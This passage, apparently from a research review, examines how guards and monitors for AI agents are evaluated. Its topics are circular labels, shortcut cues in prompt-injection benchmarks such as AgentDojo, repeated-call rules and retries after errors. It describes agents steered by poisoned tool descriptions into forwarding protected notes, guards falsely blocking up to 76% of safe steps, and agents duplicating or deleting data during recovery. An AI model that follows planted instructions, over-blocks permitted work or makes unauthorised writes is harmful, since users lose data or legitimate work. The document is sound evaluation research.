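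The separate file holds four rules that match made-up addresses in the benchmark, such as evil.com. Loading them raises accuracy to 97.0%, a gain of six scenarios, so Yang leaves them out of the headline figure. The remaining rules still overlap with the labels. Yang assigned the labels using a written rubric that names credential files such as .aws/credentials and .kube/config and requires at least a warning when an action reads one. The guard has rules for the same files. If a user asks an agent to check the settings in .kube/config, the rubric and the guard can both call for a warning even though the user wanted the file read.

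Yang's figures for older versions of the guard also show how closely the rules followed the benchmark. On the current 300 scenarios, accuracy rose from 44.3% with 22 rules to 97.7% with 86. We would expect such an increase when a developer writes rules with the test cases at hand, whether or not the guard improves on other cases.

Yang wrote the 630 scenarios in the additional set after freezing the rules, so they could have been a fair test of the frozen version. But when a scenario revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario. The reported accuracy of 96.7% therefore reflects these repairs, and Yang does not claim that it measures performance on unseen cases.

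The new scenarios did test code that the original ones had barely exercised. Turning off the component that decodes disguised shell commands did not change the results on the original benchmark, but it raised the share of missed attacks on the new set from 6.4% to 15.7%. A wider range of cases can expose such gaps, but the verdicts are not an independent judgement of what is dangerous if the same developer decides them.

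Publishing the data lets other people make that judgement. Yang invites them to dispute the labels, recommends a study of agreement between annotators, and predicts a kappa above 0.7 for verdicts. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.) If the annotators follow Yang's rubric, high agreement will show mainly that the rubric is clear. To make their labels independent of the monitor's rule, they would have to judge each action from its task and consequences, without the list of file names.

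The same dependence affects the comparison with other systems. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, reached 82.3% accuracy on the original benchmark. It missed fewer dangerous actions than AgentTrust (2.3% against 5.4%) but flagged more of the actions labelled safe (7.5% against 2.3%). Yang counts those extra flags as mistakes, and some may be. But the labels share features with AgentTrust's rules and not with the way DeepSeek-V3 classifies actions, so the size of AgentTrust's lead is uncertain.

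### Wording that fits the test

Some researchers already word such results carefully. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses digital signatures to protect a user's requirements as one agent passes them to another. This design guarantees that any later change will be detected, so the paper reports detection only as a sanity check. It also tests an attack that corrupts the requirements before they are signed. With one model, the attack raised the share of unsafe decisions from 16.7% to 97.2%, though the signatures remained valid throughout. *ToolGuardian* (2026), whose guard uses deterministic rules, cautions that "determinism is not the same as correctness". *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes its few constructed scenarios as validation of a mechanism, not as a statistical measure of security.

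Conformance test results are usually better reported as counts of passes and failures than as a percentage. The evacuation monitor refused all 33 legitimate missions, which pointed to one bug that the developers could fix. That result is not an estimate of how often the monitor would refuse legitimate missions in use.

Precision against an outside label is more informative, but the claim must still be worded exactly. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor that flags coding agents for cycling through the same states, and the label is whether the task failed. At a strict threshold, every flagged run had failed, but the flags covered only 11.3% of failures. At a looser threshold, they covered 85.2% of failures with 86.4% precision, which is only slightly above the overall failure rate. The monitor's main configuration had 85.9% precision, reported as 1.02 times the base rate, which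 implies that about 84% of all runs failed. The label also records task failure, which is not the same as being stuck.

| Test | Wording it supports | Wording it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A repeat counter against labels from its own rule | "fires on every identical repeat in the test traces" | "detects stuck agents with 100% precision" |
| Two engines with the same rules (Kekatos and colleagues) | "flags the same six of 32 time points as MonPoly" | "catches every improper evacuation flight" |
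| Language models that apply the policy (Zabolotnii) | "matches the models' reading of the policy on 72 of 72 attempts" | "makes the right decision on every merge" |
| Labels from the developer's rubric (Yang) | "agrees with the developer's labels on 95.0% of 300 scenarios" | "judges 95% of agent actions correctly" |
| Task outcomes (*Automata from Agent Traces*) | "every flagged run failed, and the flags covered 11.3% of failures" | "detects stuck agents with 100% precision" |

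## Re-scoring the same records with different labels

The two studies of dental software differed in their patients as well as their labels, so nobody can say how much of the gap in sensitivity the labels caused. An evaluator can avoid this problem by grading the same decisions twice, changing only the labels or the scoring rule. The monitor's alerts, or the agent's recorded actions, stay the same, so any difference between the two scores must come from that change.

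The size of the difference shows how much the score depends on the labels, but not which labels are right. If precision falls from 90% to 10% under a second set of labels, the first set may have counted too many of the monitor's flags as correct, or the second may have left out most of the real problems the monitor caught.

Relabelling sometimes makes little difference. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested a way of restricting agents on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. AgentDojo counts one of its attacks as successful as soon as the agent opens a specific web address, even if the request carries no private data. The researchers read all 29 runs affected by this rule and found no security violation. Those runs were 1% of the 2,940 in the test, so relabelling them could change the overall attack success rate by at most one percentage point.

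A labelling error can also count against a detector that works. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluated programs that look for planted instructions in tool results. The researchers first labelled a result as planted if it contained the attack text word for word. But AgentDojo re-wraps and escapes text that runs over several lines, so this rule labelled every result containing one type of attack as harmless. When a detector caught those attacks, its correct detections were counted as false alarms. The researchers then made the same tool call in two environments, one clean and one with the planted text, and labelled the results by comparing them.

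### Two label lists for the same alerts

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, found far larger differences among programs that detect intruders on ordinary computers. Like monitors of AI agents, these programs read a log of actions and flag the suspicious ones. They turn the log into a graph whose nodes are processes, files and network connections, and whose edges are events such as a process writing to a file. They learn what normal activity looks like and flag nodes that don't fit.

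The logs came from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which testers attacked monitored computers. Researchers have used two lists of attack nodes for one of those computers, called CADETS. The older list, which came with a detector called ThreaTrace, has 12,852 nodes in the test data, while the newer one, which came with a detector called Orthrus, has 46.

*MAGIC* (2023) introduced another detector, took its labels from ThreaTrace, and reported a precision of 94.4% on CADETS. Moon and colleagues reproduced that figure with the released program, which raised 13,575 alerts. When they scored the same alerts against the Orthrus list, only eight were on it, a precision of 0.06%. On a second computer, THEIA, precision fell from 98.2% to 0.23%. They also retrained MAGIC five times for CADETS. The retrained versions had precisions between 70% and 94% on the ThreaTrace labels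 and about 0.1% or less on the Orthrus list.

Much of the fall in MAGIC's precision comes from the newer list having far fewer nodes on it. A node picked at random has a 3.6% chance of being on the older list and a 0.013% chance of being on the newer one, so any detector will tend to have lower precision on the newer list. To separate out this effect, Moon and colleagues divide precision by prevalence, the share of all nodes that are on the list. The result, called lift, is how many times more likely an alert is to be on the list than a random node. MAGIC's alerts were better than random on both lists, with a lift of 26 on the older one and 4.6 on the newer one. Its precision fell about 1,600-fold, which is a 280-fold fall in prevalence multiplied by a 5.7-fold fall in lift.

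The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAGIC. Its released code uses the test labels to set the alert threshold, targeting a recall of 99.76% on the older list. Catching nearly all of that list's roughly 12,800 nodes takes thousands of alerts, and at most 46 of them can be on the newer list. The threshold doesn't explain everything, though, since only five of the 100 nodes that MAGIC scored as most suspicious were on the newer list.

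Neither list is clearly correct. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, report that their group made the newer labels by comparing the written account of each attack with the log by hand. They found between 41 and 123 attack nodes per dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands. They consider the earlier labels too broad for including every node within two steps of an attack node, even harmless ones. Moon and colleagues could not confirm that ThreaTrace's list was made with this two-step rule, since it has no timestamps and no record of how the nodes were chosen. The newer list also comes from the group that built Orthrus, a competing detector designed to produce short reports. A short list suits a detector that flags few nodes, though that doesn't make the list wrong.

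### Credit for alarms near a labelled node

ThreaTrace's score depends on the scoring rule as well as the labels. After ThreaTrace flags a node, the analyst is supposed to search everything within two steps of it in the graph, so *threaTrace* (2021) counts a labelled node as detected if the program flagged it or anything within two steps of it. The paper counts a flagged node without a label as a false alarm only if no labelled node is within two steps. Under this rule, it reported a precision of 0.90 on CADETS.

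Moon and colleagues ran the released version of ThreaTrace, which raised 994 alarms. They scored these alarms under all four combinations of label list and scoring rule.

| Labels | Alarms that carry a label | Precision with neighbourhood credit |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace list (12,852 nodes) | 7/994 = 0.7% | 12,847/13,690 = 93.8% |
| Orthrus list (46 nodes) | 9/994 = 0.9% | 26/704 = 3.7% |

The 93.8% is 12,847 labelled nodes divided by the sum of those nodes and 843 alarms that had no labelled node nearby, so it is not a share of the alarms. ThreaTrace flagged seven of the labelled nodes, and the other 12,840 count because ThreaTrace flagged something near them. The rule excludes the remaining 144 alarms, which had no label themselves but were close to a node that did.

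The rule has a sensible purpose, because an alarm near an attack can lead an analyst to it. But a score for that purpose would count the alarms that lead to an attack. On ThreaTrace's own list, the table implies that 151 of the 994 alarms (15%) either carried a label or were within two steps of a node that did. The original paper argued that searching around an alarm takes little work, since a node in its data had an average of only 1.8 others within two steps. The 151 alarms must have had far more nodes nearby, on average, because they account for 12,840 extra detections, or about 85 each.

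Switching to the Orthrus list slightly raises the share of alarms that are labelled but sharply lowers precision with neighbourhood credit. Two research groups that agree on the labels can therefore still publish precisions that aren't comparable, if only one of them gives neighbourhood credit.

Prevalence matters here too, because the Orthrus list is much shorter than ThreaTrace's. A random sample of 994 nodes would contain about 36 from ThreaTrace's list, but ThreaTrace found only seven, which is worse than chance. The same sample would contain about 0.13 nodes from the Orthrus list, and ThreaTrace found nine, about 70 times as many. It looks much better at picking out nodes on the Orthrus list than on its own.

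Labels can also affect a score by determining which trained version of a detector is reported. ThreaTrace's released code keeps retraining until recall on the test data exceeds 0.8 and precision exceeds 0.7. Other detectors save several versions during training and report the one that does best on the test labels. Moon and colleagues measured the effect of that choice on Orthrus and on Velox, a simpler detector, with 40 trained copies of each on each of two computers. They used a summary score between 0 and 1 that is high when a detector's ranking reaches every attack with few false alarms. Using the last saved version instead of the best one lowered the average score by between 0.16 and 0.33. Velox's average on THEIA fell from 0.755 to 0.423. The ranking of the two detectors did not change on either computer, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

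### An attack label that depended on the experimental condition

Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, found a more direct kind of circularity in one of their own experiments. They had tested whether an attacker can steer an agent through the descriptions of its tools. The agent had mock tools on a local machine for looking up the weather, checking an inventory, reading an internal note and writing to an outbox. They ran each task under three conditions. In the first, the tool descriptions were clean. In the second, a tool's description included an instruction to forward content to the outbox. In the third, a general announcement of the available tools included a similar instruction.

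The campaign produced 10,200 runs of four small open-weight models, but only 180 of the requests were distinct, and the models always gave the same output for the same input. In the first results, attacks appeared to succeed only when the descriptions were poisoned.

The grading program had made that result unavoidable. It received a flag that was on when the descriptions were poisoned and off when they were clean. After some checks for broken runs, it assigned labels as follows:

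- If the flag was off, the run was benign.
- If the flag was on and protected text had reached the outbox, the run was a "critical exploit".
- If the flag was on and the agent had used at least two tools, the run was an "attack success".
- If the flag was on and neither of these applied, the run was a "hijack attempt".

Suppose a user asks the agent to check the weather and then the inventory, and the agent does exactly that. The grader records these two calls as benign if the descriptions are clean, but as an attack success if they are poisoned, even though the agent ignored the poisoning. The grader could never record a clean run as an attack or a poisoned run that passed the initial checks as benign.

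Ahmed and Abbas kept full records of what the agents did, so they could grade the same behaviour again. Their new grader has no access to the experimental condition. It compares the calls the agent made with those the task authorised, and checks whether protected text went anywhere it shouldn't. The old grader labelled 70 requests as attack successes or hijack attempts. The new grader labelled 58 of them as authorised benign completions (22 former attack successes and 36 former hijack attempts). Of the other 12, one was still a hijack attempt, one was an ordinary task failure, and ten had output the grader could not interpret.

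In a narrower test, they kept the old grader and changed only the flag, which altered 31 "attack success" labels. Those 31 changes come from the leaked condition alone, while the 58 also reflect a new definition of an attack that requires the agent to do something unauthorised.

The new grader confirmed three of the four requests that the old one had labelled as critical exploits. In each, the agent read the internal note with permission and then sent it to the outbox without permission, and the text in the outbox matched the note exactly. All three happened with poisoned descriptions, and the agent did only what it was asked in the clean versions of the same requests. But they involved one model and two scenarios, so Ahmed and Abbas don't treat them as an attack rate. They also count the 84 of 180 requests that the new grader could not interpret as neither attacks nor successful resistance.

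The old grader had passed its software tests, which confirmed that the code ran, that it applied its rules in the right order and that nobody had altered the files. One test checked that the grader could recognise an attack, using a run with the flag on and two tools in use as its example. The person who wrote that example had made the same assumption as the person who wrote the grader, so the test confirmed the mistake. No test changed the condition while keeping the behaviour the same, and none required an attack to depart from what the user had authorised. Repeating the experiment would not have helped, because the grader would have made the same error every time.

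### The Treatment-Invariance Test

Ahmed and Abbas turned the missing check into a general procedure, the Treatment-Invariance Test. "Treatment" is the usual word for the condition that an experimenter assigns. The procedure works on any grader that takes a record of behaviour *B* and, possibly, a treatment *T*:

1. Take a finished run and fix its record of behaviour: the calls the agent made, what it had permission to do, whether it completed the task and where the data went.
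2. Grade the run with its actual treatment.
3. Replace the treatment with each of the alternatives, leave the behaviour unchanged, and grade the run again.
4. Record a violation whenever the label changes.
5. Repeat this for every run, and reject the grader as a measure of behaviour if there is even one violation.

In symbols, a grader *f* must satisfy *f*(*B*, *T*₀) = *f*(*B*, *T*₁) for every run and every pair of treatments. The old grader fails on the weather and inventory example. The new one passes because it doesn't take the treatment as an input.

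Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a grader that labelled every run benign would pass. The test only establishes that the treatment has no direct effect on the label, not that the label matches the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure.

The treatment can also get into the record of behaviour under another name. Suppose a program earlier in the pipeline writes "suspicious context: yes" into the record of every poisoned run. The test holds that entry fixed along with the rest of the behaviour, so the label doesn't change and the grader passes. Ahmed and Abbas recommend also checking that none of the grader's inputs is derived from the treatment or correlated with it. Their own checking software missed a disguised field of this kind that they planted as a test.

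People can still dispute the labels of a grader with no leak. Two people who did not know the conditions reviewed the 96 requests that the new grader could interpret, and they disagreed with it on four. In one, an agent had sent a weather report to an outside reviewer without permission. The new grader labeled this a hijack attempt because no protected text was involved, while the two people thought the attack had succeeded. The Treatment-Invariance Test can't determine which label is correct, since both depend only on what the agent did.

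An evaluator can adapt the same procedure to agent monitors by replacing the treatment with the monitor's verdict. The evaluator keeps the trace the same, changes the recorded verdict, and checks whether the label changes. This would expose a labelling model that copies the verdict it reads, but not a labeller that applies the same rule as the monitor. For example, a metric that counts identical calls uses only the trace, so it returns the same label whatever verdict the monitor recorded. To find that kind of circularity, the evaluator has to compare the two rules or get labels from another source.

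### Labels that a crude rule can predict

An evaluator who doesn't know how someone made a set of labels can still look for signs of a rule behind them. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* separates three questions that are easy to run together:

1. Can a crude rule predict the labels from a single cue, such as a phrase or the name of a tool?
2. Does the guard block more often when the cue is present?
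3. Does the guard's decision change when someone edits the cue and leaves everything else alone?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the second is worth asking but remains open. The third question relates to the second in the same way.

The audit applied all three to AgentDojo-Traj, a set of 1,220 proposed tool calls taken from AgentDojo runs, of which 352 are labeled "unsafe" and 868 "safe". AgentDojo's attacks wrap their planted text in a tag containing the word "INFORMATION". The crude rule calls a step unsafe if that tag appears anywhere in the history and the name of the current tool starts with one of 11 verbs, such as "send", "delete" or "update". It doesn't check the user's request, so it can't determine whether the user wanted the call made.

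The rule still reached an F1 of 0.802. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The rule caught 342 of the 352 unsafe steps and wrongly flagged about 159 of the 868 safe ones. A guard with no ability to judge authorisation could therefore look fairly capable on this test.

An even simpler program memorised the most common label for each tool name. Its F1 was 0.901 when the training and test steps came from the same mixture of domains. When the audit held out a whole domain, such as banking, F1 fell to 0.495, because only 211 of the 1,220 steps used a tool name that also appeared in another domain. The program guessed "safe" for all the other steps and missed all 209 unsafe ones among them. Even on the names it had seen, it called nearly everything unsafe and did barely better than chance at telling the two labels apart. An evaluator who mixes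 domains in training and testing would not see that the program fails in a new domain.

Labels can be predictable and still be correct. The tag shows that the agent has read text from an outsider, and tools that send or delete things can do more damage than tools that only read. Any reasonable label for "this agent is carrying out an attacker's instruction" should therefore be related to both the tag and the type of tool. A perfect monitoring rule would predict every correct label, whoever had assigned it. A lack of exceptions is a better sign of circularity. On AgentDojo-Traj, the tag appears in 321 safe steps as well as all 352 unsafe ones, and about 170 labels differ from the full rule's predictions, so whoever made the labels was using something besides this rule.

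Predictability limits what a good score can show. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared several intrusion detectors under one set of labels and one scoring procedure. One was a simple detector that stores the program names and paths seen in training and flags anything new. On all four main datasets, it matched or beat the selected learned detectors on key measures. Even if the labels are good, then, a high score on those measures isn't evidence that a detector has learned more than which names are familiar. A more complex model clearly improved on the other learned detectors on only one of the four datasets, where the logs held more varied information.

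### Whether a guard relies on the cue

For the second question, the audit looked only at safe steps, where every block is a false block. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model set up as a guard, blocked 74% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 11% with the tag and 0.7% without it. But steps with the tag differ from the others in many ways, including the request, the history and the real level of risk, so these gaps don't show that either guard was reacting to the tag.

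To answer the third question, the audit edited 64 steps that contained the tag, half of them safe. One edit replaced the word in the tag with "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT". Another replaced each tool's name with a meaningless code and kept its description. A third changed only the spacing of the input, to measure how much the guard's answers vary for trivial reasons. The guard judged every version three times.

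Haiku blocked all the unsafe steps in every version. It also blocked about 53% of the safe steps with the original text, 36% with the new tag and 76% with the coded tool names. The spacing edit changed that rate by only three percentage points. Luna's decisions hardly changed with either edit. In the earlier comparison, both guards had blocked more of the steps with the tag, which suggested that they might depend on it, but the edits supported this only for Haiku.

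Even Haiku's reaction may have been partly reasonable. The new tag makes it clearer that the text comes from outside, and a tool whose name is a meaningless code might deserve more suspicion. The edits were supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, but no independent reviewer checked that they did. The experiment does show that the false-block rate of an unchanged guard can range from 36% to 76% depending on how the test cases are worded.

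The audit's second dataset, AgentHarm-Traj, has 731 steps from runs in which some users ask for harmful things. Every step from the harmful collection is labeled unsafe, and every step from the benign collection is labeled safe. A guard may never see which collection a step came from, so it can't necessarily use that as a cue. But harmful runs have about seven steps each and benign runs have fewer than two, so 72% of all steps are labeled unsafe. A guard that blocked every step would get an F1 of 0.836.

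TS-Guard, a model trained to judge agents' tool calls, got an F1 of 0.902 on the same steps. When the audit weighted every run equally, regardless of length, its F1 fell to 0.719, even though its decisions and the labels were unchanged. Only 37% of the runs are harmful, so equal weighting makes unsafe cases much rarer, and false alarms reduce precision more. Balanced accuracy, which averages the guard's success on safe and unsafe cases, rose slightly from 0.754 to 0.776.

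The audit also found 16 groups of steps in which the same tool call, with the same arguments, was safe in one run and unsafe in another. TS-Guard gave the unsafe versions a higher average risk score in 11 groups and the same score in the other five. A guard that used only the tool call would have scored both versions the same, so TS-Guard must have used something in the context. The comparison can't show whether that was the user's authorisation.

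## Repeated-call rules checked against what the agent changed

The same tool call can be right at one point in a run and wrong a few steps later, even if the user's instructions stay the same. Its effect depends on the files, databases and services it acts on, which a repeat counter doesn't track. An agent should repeat a call unchanged in at least four ordinary situations.

An agent can have good reason to repeat a call. It may be polling a long job, rerunning the tests after a patch, or rereading a file it has edited because its earlier copy is out of date. It may also have to retry a failed request to create a record. A better rule could take edits and patches into account because they appear in the trace, but the progress of a job or the outcome of a failed request may be recorded only on a server.

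The share of repeated calls that are useful also varies with the agent. Chen and colleagues counted Qwen3-8B's repeated calls when its history was summarised, before and after training it to avoid loops. The last column below gives the precision of a counter that flags every repeated call, when the label is "returned nothing new".

| Agent | Steps that repeat a call and get the same result | Steps that repeat a call and get a new result | Precision of the counter |
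|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 6.6% | 8.9% | 43% |
| Summarised history | 24.9% | 10.6% | 70% |
| Summarised history, after training against loops | 2.5% | 5.8% | 30% |

The counter is the same in every row. Its precision is lowest for the agent that loops least, because most of that agent's remaining repeats are checks on something that has changed. (These are not precisions for unproductive looping, which the label does not measure.)

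### One timeout, three possible causes

Retries are harder to judge than test runs because the agent may not know what its first attempt did. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) simulates this problem with four software tasks, such as creating an issue in a project's tracker. The request times out, and when the agent looks for the issue, it gets the answer "not found". The agent receives the same text whether the request failed for good, is still running and will take effect later, or has already taken effect but the lookup read an outdated copy.

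Many services handle this with an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with the request. If another request arrives with the same key, the service doesn't repeat the work. The table shows how many issues exist at the end, and the correct number is one.

| Agent's choice | Original request failed | Original still running | Original already took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
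| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whether a retry with a different key is right therefore depends on a fact the agent can't observe. An evaluator who labelled retries by outcome would give opposite labels to the same decision made on the same evidence. Liu and colleagues score the outcome and the justification separately. They count a retry as justified if the key guarantees that it can't have a second effect. Without that guarantee, the retry is justified only if the evidence rules out that the original attempt is still in progress or has had an effect.

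The two scores can differ substantially. In one test, the prompt also showed an invalid key, described as a "Candidate recovery key". Over 40 decisions, GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key 10 times and with the invalid key 11 times, and left the other 19 cases unresolved. Each of the 11 unjustified retries would still have produced exactly one issue if the original request had failed. When the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions.

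A repeat counter that hashes all the arguments, including the idempotency key, counts the safe retry as a repeat because it is identical to the original request. It counts the retry that can create a duplicate as a new call because the key is different. Leaving the key out of the hash doesn't solve the problem, because both retries then count as repeats.

### Harm labelled from the database and the task

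Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents' retries after ordinary errors in their own code. Their data come from AppWorld, a simulated set of applications for shopping, mail, payments and other tasks. Agents write short blocks of Python that can call several functions in a row. If the third call fails, the first two have already taken effect, but the agent receives only an error message. The 13,988 recorded runs contained 1,897 failed blocks with at least one write before the failing line. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued those writes again.

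From a slightly larger list of 1,917 such episodes, they drew a random sample of 200, half from models released before 2025 and half from those released in 2025 or 2026. They replayed each run and saved copies of the databases before the failed block, after it, and at the end of the run. Comparing the first two copies shows what the failed block changed, and comparing the last two shows what the agent changed afterwards.

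An action counted as harmful if it changed the data in a way the task did not allow. Trofimov and Novikov distinguish duplication (the agent repeats an effect), destruction (it removes earlier data unrelated to the task) and wrong changes (it makes a new write the task doesn't call for). Buying the wrong product counted as harmful, but only putting it in the cart did not.

Two language models labelled each episode without being told which model the agent used. They agreed on whether there was a harmful action in 169 of the 200 episodes (kappa 0.63). The researchers settled disagreements by checking the databases. One researcher also labelled 60 of the episodes on which the models agreed, without seeing the models' labels, and matched them on 59.

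The databases showed that the failed block had changed something in 145 episodes, and the outcome was clear in 143 of these. The agent then did harm in 30 of those 143: 20 duplications, 4 cases of destruction and 6 wrong changes. Weighted to represent the full list, the rate of harm is 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

The study used these labels to grade two automatic signals. The repeat rule, Rule B, fires if the first block after the failure calls the same function as a write completed in the failed block, even if the arguments differ. The multiplicity test checks the databases for extra copies of objects that the failed block had created, or for a larger quantity in the cart.

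| Signal | Precision | Recall on duplications | Recall on all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule B | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Multiplicity test | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The table covers all 195 episodes with a clear label, of which 51 were harmful. The figures imply that Rule B flagged 23 episodes, 21 of them correctly, and missed the other 30 harmful ones.

Precision stayed high, even though the labels did not come from the rule, mainly because the rule already excluded most harmless kinds of repeat. It considers only writes after a failed block, so it never flags polling, reading or testing. Trofimov and Novikov also excluded functions that an agent can safely call twice, functions that overwrite a value, functions they had not classified, and additions to the cart that empty it first. The remaining functions create an object or add to a total, so a second call often has a second effect. A general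 repeat counter has none of these exclusions, so its precision could be much lower.

The precision also depends on how common harm was in the sample, where about one episode in four was harmful. Rule B raised two false alarms in 144 harmless episodes, or 1.4%. If only one episode in a hundred were harmful, precision would fall to 23% at the same recall and false-alarm rate. The 1.4% is also a rough estimate, because it is based on only two false alarms.

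The exclusions also cause Rule B to miss three of the harmful writes. In each, the agent repeated an earlier addition to the cart with the option that empties the cart first, which deleted the products already there. Rule B ignores calls with that option.

Of the 30 harmful episodes Rule B missed, 23 involved destruction or wrong changes. In one kind of wrong change, the agent created an address record with the text of a message in place of the street. The other seven episodes were duplications that the rule could not recognise, because it checks only one block and only the functions the failed block had completed. If the evaluator's labels had also been based on repeated calls, the 23 episodes would have counted as correct passes because they contained no duplication.

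Rule B did worse on the models of 2025 and 2026. Duplications made up only 25% of the harm in that half of the sample, and recall on all harm fell to 0.15. But 86 of the 100 episodes in that half came from a single configuration of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so the results don't show whether the change is due to newer models in general.

Labels based on databases can also be wrong. An early version of the comparison skipped large tables, so it never showed a change to the cart, and some empty snapshots made data appear to have disappeared. Seven episodes were initially labelled harmless because the comparison showed no changes, although the agent had written to tables that the snapshots did not cover. Coverage remains uneven, and 136 of the 145 confirmed episodes concern the shopping application. The multiplicity test uses the same snapshots as the labels, so a gap in coverage can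 cause both to miss the same harm. Rule B uses the record of calls, so it is less exposed to this problem.

### Blocking by call content

A guard could try to prevent duplication by refusing any write with the same content as an earlier successful one. Trofimov and Novikov calculated what such a guard would have done in the recorded runs under three definitions of "the same". The strict definition ignores only the order of the arguments and the login details. The lenient one also ignores six option flags. The loosest compares only the fields that identify the object, the quantity and the amount.

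| | Strict | Lenient | Loosest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful writes matched, of 132 | 100 | 104 | 118 |
| Harmful recoveries with every harmful write matched, of 30 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| – Duplication, of 20 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| – Destruction, of 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| – Wrong change, of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes required by the task that also matched | 250 | 254 | 254 |
| Episodes with such required writes | 30 | 30 | 30 |

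The guard would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 episodes, but it would also have matched writes that the task required in 30 episodes, 23 of which had no harm to prevent.

For example, an agent adds a product to a shopping cart, later clears the cart, and has an order rejected. To place the next order, it must add the same product again, with a call identical to the first. An idempotency guard would leave the cart empty and return the stored result of the first call, so the agent would receive a false confirmation that the product is in the cart.

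A looser definition catches more harm but raises the risk of false matches. In one task, gpt-oss-20b saved 13 copies of an address under new names, and only the loosest definition matched them. That definition ignores both the name and the street, so it would also match two addresses that are different.

A script counted the required writes by applying a fixed rule to the state of the cart. All the required writes it found are calls to two cart functions. The rule doesn't cover a second payment or a second message that a task needed, so the true number may be higher. The script may also misclassify some cart additions, because it doesn't interpret each task as a person would.

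In total, the guard would have matched about 850 successful writes that nobody had labelled harmful. The script classed about 250 of them as required, and the other 600 or so were neither labelled harmful nor known to be necessary. The strict guard's precision is a little over 10% if all 850 count as false blocks, and about 29% if the 600 are left out. Both figures are for individual writes over whole episodes, so they aren't directly comparable with Rule B's per-episode precision of 0.91.

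The estimate of prevented harm is an upper limit because it assumes that an agent would not change its arguments after a refusal. In a small pilot, Trofimov and Novikov had gpt-oss-20b continue from 17 failed blocks and attach its own identifier to each write. A wrapper around the functions returned the stored result if the model reused an identifier. Harm occurred in six of the 17 continuations without the wrapper, five with it, and seven when the researchers also rejected writes that bypassed it. The model tended to give a repeated operation a new identifier, which is the unsafe kind of retry in the timeout example. The pilot used one model and one prompt, and the differences in harm are too small to show that the wrapper had any effect.

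### Comparing results, patches and states

Requiring the same result as well as the same call can improve a repeat rule. Chen and colleagues define a loop as a call that matches an earlier one, apart from spacing and argument order, and returns a byte-identical result. In one of their runs, an agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It asked for the next unvisited server three times and received the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, uses a similar rule but requires four identical calls and results.

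This definition does not flag an agent that rereads a changed file or gets new test results, but it still flags polling that keeps getting the same answer. It works better for calls that look something up than for calls that change something, where it can miss real harm. For example, two identical purchases would normally return different order numbers, so the second would not count as a loop.

Extending the definition to near-duplicates would probably make it worse. With the full history available, tasks with an exact loop had 1.62 times the odds of failing of tasks without one. For calls that were merely similar, the odds ratio was 0.68, so they were more common in tasks the agent solved.

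Training an agent against loops can also discourage reasonable repeats. Chen and colleagues tested 80 points in the runs where an earlier call had already returned a different result, so repeating it made sense. The original model repeated the call 51.7% of the time, and the trained model 36.1%. At points where the agent had really looped, the rate fell from 16.5% to 8.3%.

A repeated-call rule can restart its count of test runs after each patch. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,200 agent runs at every patch, grouped repeated runs of the same tests between patches, and flagged all but the last in each group. In one example, Claude Code ran the same test eight times without changing its patch and kept getting the same module error. Unlike a plain counter, this rule would not flag an agent for rerunning the tests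 after each edit.

Even so, some of the flagged test runs had a purpose. Hu and colleagues found that agents sometimes reran a test because its output had been cut short or was unclear. The rerun may waste money, but blocking it would leave the agent without the error message. The rule as described also ignores other changes, such as installing a missing package before the rerun. And a guard can't apply the rule while the agent is working, because nobody knows yet which test run will be the last before the next patch, so the rule works only for labelling finished traces.

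Indirect evidence suggests that many of the flagged runs were avoidable. Hu and colleagues gave the agents seven general instructions, including one to rerun tests only after a code change or new evidence. In one configuration, flagged test runs fell by 39% and cost fell by 42%, while the share of tasks solved went from 72.5% to 73.0%. The instructions also changed other agent behavior, so the savings did not come from the test runs alone.

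A more general approach is to count a repeated action only if the agent's observed state is also unchanged. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stop Going in Circles* for Jev, a fast model that picks its next action from a list. The state included details such as the agent's location, its inventory and the actions available to it. In a text-based navigation game, Jev solved all 36 tasks in which it never took the same action a third time in the same state, but only three of the 64 in which it did. Successful runs can therefore include repetition even under this stricter definition, though few did in this game.

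In the same study, the control that raised the agent's success most prevented fewer repeats than two less successful ones. Yu and colleagues first tried two controls that made Jev choose another action when it was about to repeat one too often. These cut excess repeats in the game from 5,462 to 42 and 37, and raised success from 39% to 62%. Handing control to a language model for up to two steps left 282 excess repeats but raised success to 97%. An evaluator who measured only repetition would have preferred the first two controls.

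### Asking whether the agent is making progress

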